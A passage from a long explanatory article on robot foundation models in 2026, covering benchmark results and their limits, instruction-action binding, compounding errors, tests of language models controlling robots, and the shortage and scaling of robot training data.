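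Homes are harder because every flat is different. X Square began a home-cleaning service with 58.com, a Chinese platform for local services, in March 2026, and in May it started placing robots with households for longer stays. In the cleaning service, the robots work alongside professional cleaners, so a clean flat is weak evidence of how much of the work the robot did. A record of which chores the robot finished, and how often the cleaner had to redo them, would be more useful than any of the conference demonstrations. Those included a robot hand that unpacked a fan, switched it on and checked that it was running, and a two-armed robot that arranged flowers for visitors and changed its plan when someone moved the vase.

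### Near-perfect scores and changed scenes

Many of the highest scores in the field come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks and 67 objects. Developers typically fine-tune a model on LIBERO's demonstrations, then test it on the same tasks with small variations. A model called SimpleVLA-RL succeeds in 99.1% of attempts.

SimpleVLA-RL scored 8.0% on a newer benchmark, *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), placing second to last among 12 models tested without fine-tuning. The benchmark's tasks separately target abilities such as recognising objects, understanding spatial relations and combining several skills. The tasks come in pairs, one close to the kind of material that models train on and one further from it. On average, the models scored 32.9% on the close tasks and 7.2% on the distant ones.

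Spatial reasoning was the weakest ability overall, at 13.0%, and was already weak on the close tasks. Combining skills was worst on the distant tasks, where nine of the 12 models scored zero.

Xiao and colleagues also disturbed the scenes in ways that a real workplace might, for example by changing what the camera saw or shifting objects. The models' average robustness score was 16.5 under one kind of disturbance and 2.9 under three kinds at once. Such combinations are common in a real kitchen, where the light may change while someone moves the chopping board.

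The 99.1% score is valid, but it measures only how well a model repeats what it practised. Part of the drop on *VLA-GAUGE* also comes from unfamiliarity, since the models had never trained on its objects and scenes. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on data aimed at its weak spots, its score rose by 72.4 points on scenarios they had held back. So the architecture can apparently learn these things, but the model had lacked suitable data. This success again came after preparation, though, and someone had to find the model's weaknesses first, whereas a household robot will also have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

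*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead started from tasks that the models had been trained to do. Its simulated benchmark has 28 tasks for one or two robot arms, from lifting a cube to threading and stacking with both hands. The 19 test conditions change one thing at a time, such as the colour of the table, the position of the camera or the size of the object, and a final condition changes everything together. Each combination of task and condition gets 200 attempts, which keeps the margin of error below seven percentage points. That is very precise compared with tests on real robots, where 30 attempts is a lot.

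Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, the older method that introduced action chunks. π0.5 handled visual changes better, as one would hope from a model trained on a lot of web data. Changing the instruction hardly affected ACT, even replacing it with random English words or removing it. A policy that succeeds despite random words must be working out its task from the scene, so it will do well only when the scene allows one task. An average over all conditions can hide this weakness, because a policy can score well by ignoring the instruction as well as by understanding it.

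Benchmark scores also go out of date quickly. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, the best reported score rose from 13.07 to 20.07 with a Xiaomi model in July 2026, and then to 42.59 in November. This is a threefold improvement only if all three entries ran the same tasks under the same rules. ifanr reports that WALL-OSS-1.0 took first place on RoboDojo's single-model track, which implies that the benchmark has more than one ranking. Even if the scores are comparable, a model can climb a public ranking because its developers have learned what scores well on the benchmark.

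### How an instruction can trigger a memorised movement

Benchmarks score a failed attempt as zero, whatever the robot did. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what robots did in failed attempts. In one example, a simulated robot running π0.5 had practised putting a bowl on a cabinet. When told to put a plate there, it grasped the bowl cleanly and put it on the cabinet instead.

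Chen and colleagues distinguish changes to a task that leave the practised movement correct, such as a reworded instruction or a bowl in a new colour, from changes that require a different movement, because two objects have swapped places or the instruction names a new goal. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a successor to NVIDIA's GR00T, on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with both kinds of change. Both models did well when the practised movement was still correct, but when the task required a different one, their success rates were at least 42 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

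They then examined 381 attempts by π0.5 under changes designed to expose the problem. In 69% of them, the robot carried out a movement it had practised, usually the one from the original task, sometimes one from another task, and occasionally a mixture. In 27%, it did what the new situation required or came close. Only 4% of the attempts ended in aimless motion. GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly, with practised movements in 73% of attempts and correct or nearly correct ones in 14%.

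People assigned these labels by watching the attempts, which required some judgement. A second person independently labelled 117 of the attempts and mostly agreed. The share of practised movements rises to 87% if two test conditions where the practised movement could still have been right are excluded.

When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it, so the robots were not just replaying a recording. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went to the target's old position and took whatever was there. In nine attempts they swapped the objects and then shifted them, and each time the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position. The instruction had selected a familiar movement, and the camera input only adjusted it. Chen and colleagues call this instruction-action binding.

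It can be written compactly. A policy that has understood the task chooses its action *a* from both the scene *s* and the instruction ℓ, so its behaviour is π(*a* | *s*, ℓ). A bound policy behaves more like

$$\pi(a \mid k(\ell)),$$

where *k*(ℓ) is the practised instruction that most resembles the new one. If "put the plate on the cabinet" most resembles "put the bowl on the cabinet", the robot moves the bowl.

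Training allows this because each instruction in LIBERO's demonstrations nearly always comes with almost the same movement. Flow matching teaches the network the average correction over all demonstrations that fit the current scene and instruction. If the instruction alone determines the movement, that average is the same whether or not the network uses the objects' positions, so a policy that ignores them fits the training data as well as one that uses them. More demonstrations of the same sort don't help. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of LIBERO's data used for training from 25% to 100%, success on the harder changes stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

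Researchers also replaced the internal results of π0.5's backbone with ones computed from a different task, then let the robot continue. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. This is good evidence that the internal results steer the choice of movement. It doesn't isolate the role of the instruction's words, since the replacement also contained the other task's starting image. The arm never completed the other task because it no longer had a live view.

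The training data should therefore include scenes in which the same instruction requires different movements, so that the instruction alone doesn't determine the movement. In simulation, Chen and colleagues created such scenes by mirroring existing ones and checking that the mirrored movement still worked. They also trained on each original scene and its mirrored version in the same step.

In a first attempt on one set of tasks, mirroring the scenes from front to back reduced success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes looked so much like the originals on camera that the model could not distinguish which movement was required. Left-to-right mirroring, which moves objects clearly across the image, worked.

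On LIBERO-PRO, the full method raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. The largest gain came on a real UR5e arm, with objects in positions absent from the training data. The ordinary model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts (8%), and the retrained one in 35 of 40 (88%). Both models were trained on 400 demonstrations, so the difference came from which scenes the demonstrations covered and how the training paired them.

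This is encouraging for robotics, but it casts doubt on published scores, since a robot with an 8% success rate at new positions might have looked excellent at the old ones. The remedy is only partial, because in simulation the retrained π0.5 still failed in about four of ten attempts with swapped objects.

The findings apply most directly to models fine-tuned on narrow data. π0.7 was trained on much more varied data, and its success in putting dishes into the bin suggests it is less tied to the patterns in its training data. However, Ai and colleagues chose only two such reversed tasks, and the model needed subgoal images to succeed at one of them.

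### How errors compound over several steps

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and a success rate that sounds high for one step can be poor for the whole job. If a robot completes each step with probability 0.95, and the steps are independent, it completes ten in a row with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

It fails at the job two times in five, although it fails at any given step only one time in twenty.

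| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The robot needs a success rate of about 99% at each step to finish a ten-step job 90% of the time. Raising that rate from 95% to 99% means eliminating four out of five remaining failures, which is often harder than reaching 95%.

The steps in a real task are not fully independent. In the extreme case, a robot might do everything right in 95% of kitchens and nothing right in the others, so a ten-step task would succeed as often as a single step. An error in one step can also make the next more likely to fail. For example, a robot might place a cup too close to the edge, which still counts as a success, and then knock it off with its next movement.

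The calculation also assumes that the first mistake ends the job. If the robot instead notices every failure and gets one more try, again with a 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and a ten-step job about 98% of the time. If it can retry after only half of its failures, because the rest leave something broken, spilled or out of reach, the ten-step figure falls to about 77%. Recovery can therefore improve long jobs as much as a more skilful first attempt, but only if the robot notices its mistakes, such as putting the bowl where the plate should go.

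This helps explain why parcel sorting is one of the robots' early paid jobs. Each of the 10,000 parcels is a separate short task, so a mistake with one does not affect the next. At a hypothetical success rate of 95%, the line would mishandle 500 parcels, which may or may not be acceptable. Cooking the sweet potato takes only a few steps, but the whole task fails if any of them fails.

### Which results have outsiders checked?

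Physical Intelligence ran and scored the π0.7 trials itself, and the human operators in the shirt test were its own staff. The figures for WALL-OSS-1.0 come from X Square, and Exame notes that they are not from an independent evaluation. ifanr reports that researchers and companies can now use WALL-OSS-1.0 through an online interface, so outsiders could repeat some of the tests on their own robots. They can't yet inspect the main model, because X Square has so far released only test versions of a smaller variant. It has promised to publish the main model's code and weights later.

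University groups have done more testing with older models. Chen and colleagues, at two universities in Taiwan, tested the official versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Xiao and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University in Shenyang, ran the same tests on 12 models. Morgan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California, trained and tested π0.5 themselves, and found that results in their simulator followed the same trends as results on real robots. These groups had no product to defend, and between them they found that models scored high on practised tasks but much lower when something important changed.

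The proposed remedies have had less scrutiny than the criticisms. The people who invented the retraining method measured the rise from 8% to 88% themselves, on one type of robot arm. The group that designed the *VLA-GAUGE* benchmark also reported the 72.4-point gain on it. Xiao and colleagues have released their tests, demonstrations and fine-tuned models, so others can check that gain without needing a robot.

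## Why does skill with language not bring skill with a body?

A language model can explain how a person gets up off the floor and write out the physics of balance. In 2026 several groups tested how much this knowledge helps with controlling a robot, using general-purpose models that had not been trained on robot movements. The models usually work out what should happen next, but they lose track of where they are, handle contact badly and take seconds to make decisions that a legged robot needs in milliseconds.

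*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from five companies, including six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The bodies ranged from simple systems, such as a pendulum that has to stay upright, to a robot arm, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. Most tests ran in simulation, and a few ran on a real Go2.

### From motor torques to supervision

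A language model can get the Go2 across a room in several ways. Under direct control, it sets the torque, or turning force, of every motor at every time step. Under programmatic control, it writes a Python program that reads the sensors and sets the motors without further input from the model. It can also train a policy by reinforcement learning, writing the reward function and choosing the network and training schedule. Or it can use a policy that someone has already trained to move the legs, and command only the speed and direction of travel.

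The robot arm is bolted down, so it doesn't need to balance. Under direct control, the language model gave the arm the same kind of seven-number command that OpenVLA outputs. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the objects' coordinates.

| Task | What the language model supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stand a collapsed humanoid up | Motor commands, a program or a newly trained policy | No model succeeded even once |
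| Keep the quadruped balanced | A program | Nearly two seconds for the best models |
| 40 kitchen tasks with the arm | Hand movements | 0 to 5.5% success |
| 11 navigation tasks with the quadruped | Speed and direction, over a pretrained gait | 54 out of 100 for the best model |

Berman and colleagues also combined all the results except navigation into one normalised average, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The average mixes success rates with measures such as how long a ball stays in the air, so 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview succeeded in 39% of its attempts.

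The 5.5% on the arm, also from Mythos Preview, was 11 successes in 200 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. MolmoAct, a VLA, scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Some progress doesn't show up in the success rates, because newer models generally got further before failing, and Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4.

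### Two hundred times too slow

Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling the legged robots in real time requires about 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the models managed 0.2 to 0.4. The shortfall is therefore a factor of

$$\frac{83}{0.4} \approx 208 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{83}{0.2} = 415,$$

which inference speed would have to double eight or nine times to close.

A simple model of a falling robot shows why this matters so much. Treat the humanoid as a weight balanced at height *h* above its feet. Once it starts to tip, its lean θ grows roughly as

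$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\, e^{t/\sqrt{h/g}},$$

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. With *h* at 0.7 metres, √(*h*/*g*) is about 0.27 seconds. In the 12 milliseconds between decisions at 83 a second, the lean grows by about 5%, which a small correction can undo. In the 2.5 seconds that a fast language model needs, it would grow by a factor of thousands, so the robot is on the floor long before the next command arrives.

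Because inference is slow, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command for the legs. The models still could not get the humanoid to stand. Slow inference would be enough to stop these models from balancing a real humanoid directly, but it can't be why they failed in the simulator. It doesn't explain the poor results with the arm either, because although that simulation kept running, the arm waits until it receives a command.

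### Why supervision made a good policy worse

On the arm, the language models could also supervise MolmoAct. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. On the 40 kitchen tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, even though the supervisor could have accepted every movement. Every pair still did far better than the same language model controlling the arm directly.

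The two success rates suggest why. Imagine a supervisor that takes over a fifth of MolmoAct's attempts at random and then succeeds 5.5% of the time. The pair's success rate falls to

$$0.8 \times 86\% + 0.2 \times 5.5\% \approx 70\%.$$

Even a supervisor that took over only the attempts MolmoAct was about to fail would raise the success rate from 86% to only about 87%. These figures are only an illustration, because the real supervisors edited single movements rather than taking over whole attempts, but a model that controls a robot poorly can do much worse by overriding a good controller and can hardly do better. Mythos Preview did worse as a supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

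It is hard to say how large the loss was. Berman and colleagues write in their summary that the best supervisors close most of the gap, but they later write that every model did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone.

Supervision by a language model helped on tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone. Berman and colleagues wrote three new tasks in familiar kitchens, and MolmoAct failed all of them on its own, so overriding it could not make the results worse. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant portion of these tasks, in 36 attempts. Opus 4 and 4.1 did poorly and accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on the old tasks, where doing so had looked like good judgement only because the proposals were usually good.

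### How far to trust the study

Anthropic tested its own models on tasks its team chose and averaged the results with its own formula. All models received the same prompts, which gives some protection against favouritism. However, most comparisons rest on 35 attempts per model, which leaves a margin of error of about 17 percentage points for a success rate near 50%. The ranking of models is therefore less reliable than the reported failures, which a company has little reason to invent. There were too few runs on the real Go2 for any statistics.

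The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Robocurve, an independent robotics evaluator, tested Astra on a real robot arm. According to Understanding Robots, success at putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at this task, but in only 2 of 20 at fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot.

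*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes a larger test on RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark where scores have risen so quickly. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts across 42 tasks, and its score of 28.97 was higher than those of 40 publicly available policies. Two other language models did much worse through the same interface. The researchers also tried Astra on a real robot but had to stop because of unsafe actions.

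Astra's lead came largely from skill with language. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that some RoboDojo tasks, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, need some knowledge but little dexterity. Astra did very well on those but struggled with precision tasks such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models were stronger. Another model might have ranked first if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

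In a simulated test by Nvidia with a different set of tasks, Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time when it ran as an agent in a continuing coding session, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia did not run that model itself. Each of Astra's successes cost about $36.40 in computing fees. When Astra controlled the robot more directly, its success rate fell to 66.3%, each success cost about $1.96, and each decision took an average of 18.56 seconds.

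General models used to mostly fail at moving a robot arm. They can now do many simple tasks with one, though slowly and at some expense, and precise tasks remain hard.

### Four explanations

Moravec attributed the gap between reasoning and moving to evolution, and measured the difficulty of each in computing power. The second part of his account has not held up well. If computing power were the missing ingredient, the largest models should have been the best at moving long ago. Yet π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, while outside estimates put Astra in the trillions. The difference is that MolmoAct and π0 were trained on movement.

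In terms of data, the evolutionary explanation is that text leaves out physical skills that people take for granted. A written proof contains every step, so training on enough proofs covers the whole skill. But a recipe that includes cracking an egg leaves out how hard to hit it, because every reader already knows. Explanations of why today's models struggle differ mainly over which missing piece matters most.

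**Too little data on force and contact.** Berman and colleagues did not test this explanation, since every model on the arm received the gripper's force readings and none had been trained to use them. The evidence comes from *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, which reports that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when moving an object within a robot hand. Astra did better when it chose the target and prepared the grip, and a trained policy then made the movement.

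In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues added pictures and text to the training of robot policies. They compared 89 policies over 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. The extra material made the policies better at unfamiliar tasks, at coping with changed lighting or textures, and at following instructions. It made no statistically significant difference on tasks the policies had already practised. To teach long, delicate jobs such as pouring ingredients into soup, the researchers still collected 200 demonstrations of each. These results fit the view that language helps a robot choose the right movement but has to be combined with recordings of movement, which are far scarcer than text.

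The paused simulator rules out slow inference as the main cause of the failures in July, but slow inference still limits what anyone can do with the results. Huxiu reports that when Astra drove a walking quadruped directly at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted only five seconds because the model could not keep up. Claude Opus 5 put a block into a bowl covered with paper, but it took seven minutes, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

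Part of the delay comes from the connection between model and robot. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. When Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once, its successes rose from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model. Differences in this connection also make results from different groups hard to compare. *JustRUA* (2026) lists five systems that each have their own interfaces and ways of perceiving the scene.

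Berman and colleagues have their best evidence for weak spatial memory, because they changed one thing at a time. When they gave the models steering the quadruped its heading in degrees, as text, navigation improved for every model and setting they tried. Overlaying distances on the camera image made little difference and slightly hurt the stronger models. For the robot arm, they added a cursor that the model could move over the gripper's camera image to look up what object was there and how far away it was. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks then rose from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 successes in 50 attempts).

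The real Go2's failures are consistent with this. No model could steer the robot once around the office corridors, whichever aids the model had. Some missed the opening where they should have turned, and others continued as if they had turned when they had not. One steered toward a glass door that reflected its target. An older experiment, Butter-Bench, gave similar results. Its language models sent a robot vacuum cleaner simple commands such as "rotate", so they did not have to coordinate motors. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model still completed only 40% of tasks, compared with 95% for people.

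**Lack of practice with feedback.** On the simple control toys, most old and new models did about equally badly at their first attempt, but the newer ones then pulled ahead because they learned more from failure. One toy was a pinball game that Berman and colleagues invented, so the models could not have read about it. But the learning was short-lived. When the researchers deleted most of the history of an attempt with the arm, only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse, which suggests that the other models had been using little more than the last few steps.

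A navigation test without a camera shows the limit more clearly. The model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all its commands in advance. After one practice run, Mythos Preview did well. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports a similar failure in a simulator where agents have to work out how to build structures from blocks. The agents put some blocks in place but usually did not learn the skills needed for harder structures.

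The July study therefore gives the most support to weak spatial memory and a poor sense of exactly where objects are. These can't be the whole explanation, since Mythos Preview still failed two thirds of its attempts with the cursor. Contact with objects looks like the more persistent problem in later results. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine newer models control a simulated G1, with a separate controller to keep it balanced and five practice runs per task. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, according to Laurente-Ticong. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. Whenever the robot put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

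### Do language models lack a model of the world?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, thinks the problem is more fundamental than any of these. He believes that acting in the world requires a model that predicts the consequences of actions, and that language models do not learn one. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) cites him for the objection that language models lack a strong enough understanding of causes and physics.

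The failures that best fit this view occur in tasks where looking again does not help. In the long hallway course, the model has to foresee where each command will leave the robot. In another task, invisible walls block the way to a visible goal, and the robot has to infer where they are from its own blocked movements. Opus 4.7 scored 3% on the invisible-wall task, down from 15% for the previous model.

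Isola, a professor at MIT, replies that these limitations are "starting to melt away", and expects general models to use robots as they already use calculators and web search. He adds that what people still call language models now work with more than language. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed descriptions in words, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models must have been getting something from the images that the descriptions left out.

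The rise from 5% to 95% at putting a block in a bowl is better evidence for Isola's side, especially if general training caused it. Anthropic says that its own models' progress with a robot dog came from general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve their robotics. OpenAI's researchers apparently changed their minds. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), at the start of 2026 they thought the best route to robots was video models such as Sora, which have to predict how a scene will develop. In November OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and said that general models such as Astra could do the job directly. The company was also cutting costs, so the decision is only weak evidence about the technology.

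LeCun's defenders can answer that the block and the bowl stand still, so a model can succeed with little foresight by moving the hand slightly, checking the result, and correcting the error. Catching a slipping cup requires prediction because there is no time to check and correct. Anthropic found that its latest models still struggled to make the robot dog move a beach ball precisely, which people could do after some practice. But the ball keeps rolling while the model computes its next command, so slow inference may explain the difficulty as much as poor prediction does. A fair test would pause the simulator and have the model predict where the ball will be.

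The appeal to tools is a weaker objection to LeCun than it seems, because in both cases another system supplied a skill that the language model lacked. The humanoid in the November test stayed upright because of a separate controller, and Galbot's best results came from pairing Astra with π0.5. Even if LeCun is right about language models, robots may still become useful quickly, because a system can get its foresight and reflexes from a smaller network trained on movement. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expects such small models to remain necessary anyway, since a large model runs on distant servers and would make the robot depend on a constant connection.

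Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, disagrees, and told Understanding Robots that one large model could eventually both reason and move well. For the next few years, that possibility matters less than Isola's point about how such systems spread. A general model needs only access to a robot's sensors and motors, so a software update could make robots that people already own much more capable. For now, the updated robots would be able to interpret nearly any request but, judging by the laundry task, would often fail to pick up the requested object.

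## Is the shortage of robot data a lasting obstacle?

Developers of language models collected text that people had already written for their own reasons, such as selling a car or arguing about a film. Movement leaves no such record. A video of someone folding a towel shows the hands but not the motor commands that would make a robot fold one, so somebody has to produce those commands.

Robot data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, calls this a variant of puppeteering. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of the operator's skilled work and an hour on an expensive machine. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi recorded 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels. One full-time operator would need more than four months to record this much data.

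### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Ambi Robotics, put a number on the shortage in August 2025. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time held about one year of experience, and many operators working in parallel had needed just under a year to record it. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a vision-language model, and collection continues at the same rate, the wait is

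$$\frac{100{,}000 \text{ years of data}}{1 \text{ year of data per year}} = 100{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

The collection rate is the easiest assumption to check. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week, according to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. That is 520,000 hours a year, or about 59 years of round-the-clock experience. The wait falls to

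$$\frac{100{,}000}{59} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ years},$$

which is still hopeless. If the amount collected each year also doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the eleventh year. Generalist's own figures don't show that kind of growth yet. Its collection grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to "over half a million" in April 2026. If the total was only just over half a million, that is about 10,600 hours a week, close to the rate it had already reported.

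The size of the shortage also depends on what counts as robot data. Generalist trains its base models without any data from robots, using recordings of people who wear cheap sensing devices while they work. Goldberg's calculation covers only video paired with robot motion commands, so on a strict reading it would exclude these recordings.

Nobody has shown that robots need as much data as language models, and this is the argument's weakest assumption. A 20-year-old has at most 20 years of physical experience and can do almost any household job, although Moravec would reply that most of the preparation came from evolution. Reading time is also an odd unit for comparing the two kinds of data, because an hour of robot data contains far more raw numbers than an hour of reading, and many more of them are repetitive.

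### How much data there is now

Public teleoperation datasets are small. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists the data sources for one recent model, including 1,794 hours from the AgiBot collection and 1,007 from DROID. Companies have used much more data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a model trained on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which used three times as much data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses recordings of people carrying handheld robot grippers, and *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses first-person video.

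| Model or dataset | Date | Hours | Who or what moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | January 2026 | about 20,000 | Nine types of two-armed robot |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | April 2026 | over 500,000 | People wearing sensing devices |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | July 2026 | about 60,000 | Robots (50,000) and people (10,000) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | over 100,000 | People holding robot grippers |
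| Open-HumanWAM | November 2026 | 50,000 | People, on first-person video |

Ma and colleagues also cite a model called Dyna-2, whose developers report a million hours of first-person video. The largest collections have therefore grown mainly by adding data recorded without a robot.

Raw totals can overstate how much data is usable, because developers discard a lot of it. Wu and colleagues started with about 90,000 hours of robot data and kept 50,000. They dropped recordings in which the robot jerked or hardly moved, or in which the video didn't match the sensor readings. Ma and colleagues kept less than half of 104,289 hours of video. In much of the rest, the hands left the picture, their estimated position jumped, or nothing happened for long stretches.

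### What would a scaling law have to show?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with the amount of data, computing power or parameters. Generalist fitted one to its GEN-0 model:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here *L* is the error in predicting the next action on a given task, *D* is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and $D_c$ and α are constants the researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If α were 0.2, for example, halving the error would take 32 times as much data.

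Prediction error is a poor measure of task success. An error of a centimetre is harmless while the hand moves through open air, but an error of a millimetre can stop a key from entering a lock. The average error can therefore fall a lot without the robot opening any more doors. A good grasp from the right also counts as an error if the person in the recording grasped from the left.

To be useful for forecasting, a scaling law would have to correctly predict how well robots will succeed at tasks after training on a larger dataset, before anyone does that training, with the model and the fine-tuning unchanged. No company has published a test of such a prediction for real robots.

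Generalist comes close on prediction error. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16 sets of tasks it examined, and a formula relating error to the amount of data fitted the results well. In blind tests on real robots, models with more pretraining data also had higher success rates after 5.6 hours of task-specific training. But Generalist reports those success rates in a chart and gives no formula for them. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, also required more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

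Generalist's next model, GEN-1, reached an average success rate of 99% with about an hour of robot data per task. GEN-0 had averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a version without pretraining had averaged 19%. These averages match the results on the three tasks for which Generalist gives figures for all three models, which are servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning, more computing power and new methods for running the model, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise from 64% to 99% came from the data.

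Wu and colleagues measured how often LingBot-VLA completed real-robot tasks. Its success rate on 25 tasks rose steadily as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and they saw no sign of a plateau. But the model was still far from commercially useful. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks, the best version succeeded in 16.87% of attempts, even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 succeeded in 13.00% under the same conditions.

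In the cleanest test, Xiaomi pretrained the same model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of data, gave each version the same further training, and tested it on four household tasks in unfamiliar places. The robot succeeded 26% of the time without any pretraining on movement, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, and 75% with 20,000 hours.

The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 percentage points, while the two before it added about 8 each. If every further doubling added 6, the robot would reach 95% at about 200,000 hours. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the gains were already shrinking. The 6 points could also be partly luck, because the tests may have been small. The success rates at putting away shoes for three model sizes were 58%, 75% and 92%, which match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If the samples were that small, a difference of 6 points means little,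 but the rise from 26% to 75% is much too large to dismiss.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* says these experiments used 20,000 hours of data because the computing budget was limited. Xiaomi had five times as much data available, so computing was a tighter constraint than data, at least in this study.

### Video of people

Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubts that it can teach robots much, because software can't recover precise three-dimensional hand movements from flat pictures. Ma and colleagues nevertheless took about four fifths of their 50,000 hours of data from internet videos, using software to estimate hand positions. They reduced each hand to eight numbers: three for its position, four for its orientation, and one for how far open a gripper in its place would be, based where possible on the gap between thumb and index finger. They used the same eight numbers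 for each of the robot's grippers, so one model could learn from both human and robot data.

The path of the hand and the variety of objects and rooms carry over to the robot, but the other three fingers and the force of the grip do not. Ma and colleagues also left out walking, because a person's head and body movements in such videos mostly have little to do with the task.

They then tested the robot on 20 real tasks without task-specific training, giving it a picture of the desired result. With 14,600 hours of robot data, it succeeded 20.0% of the time. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. So Goldberg was too pessimistic about noisy hand movements, but the robot still failed more than two thirds of the time with four times as much data.

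Human video helped much more when a robot had to do a practised task in changed surroundings. With a different tablecloth and lighting, average success on four tasks was 2.5% without the video and 67.5% with it. In simulation, adding hours of video raised success faster when those hours covered new tasks and places.

Lin and colleagues benefited less from human video because they used it differently. They trained a network to learn its own codes for the movements in 2,271 hours of video, and these codes helped only when robot data was scarce. Captions that a vision-language model wrote for the videos were more useful, especially for recognising unfamiliar objects. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they did not track the hands explicitly, but they suggested it as future work.

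Handheld grippers avoid part of the translation problem. The person holds much the same tool that the robot will use, so finger movements don't need to be converted. Arm movements may not transfer, because a person can reach around an obstacle in ways that a robot's joints may not allow. Xiaomi still needed a second stage of training with about 10,000 hours of data, more than 7,200 of them from its own robots. GEN-1 used far less robot data, but its developers trained it separately for each task. Google DeepMind (2026) says that one of its models can adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data, which would further reduce the share of robot-specific data.

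### Simulation

Simulation works well for training legged robots. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single policy on about 1,000 computer-generated robot bodies, including humanoid, four-legged and six-legged ones. The policy then controlled real robots without further training.

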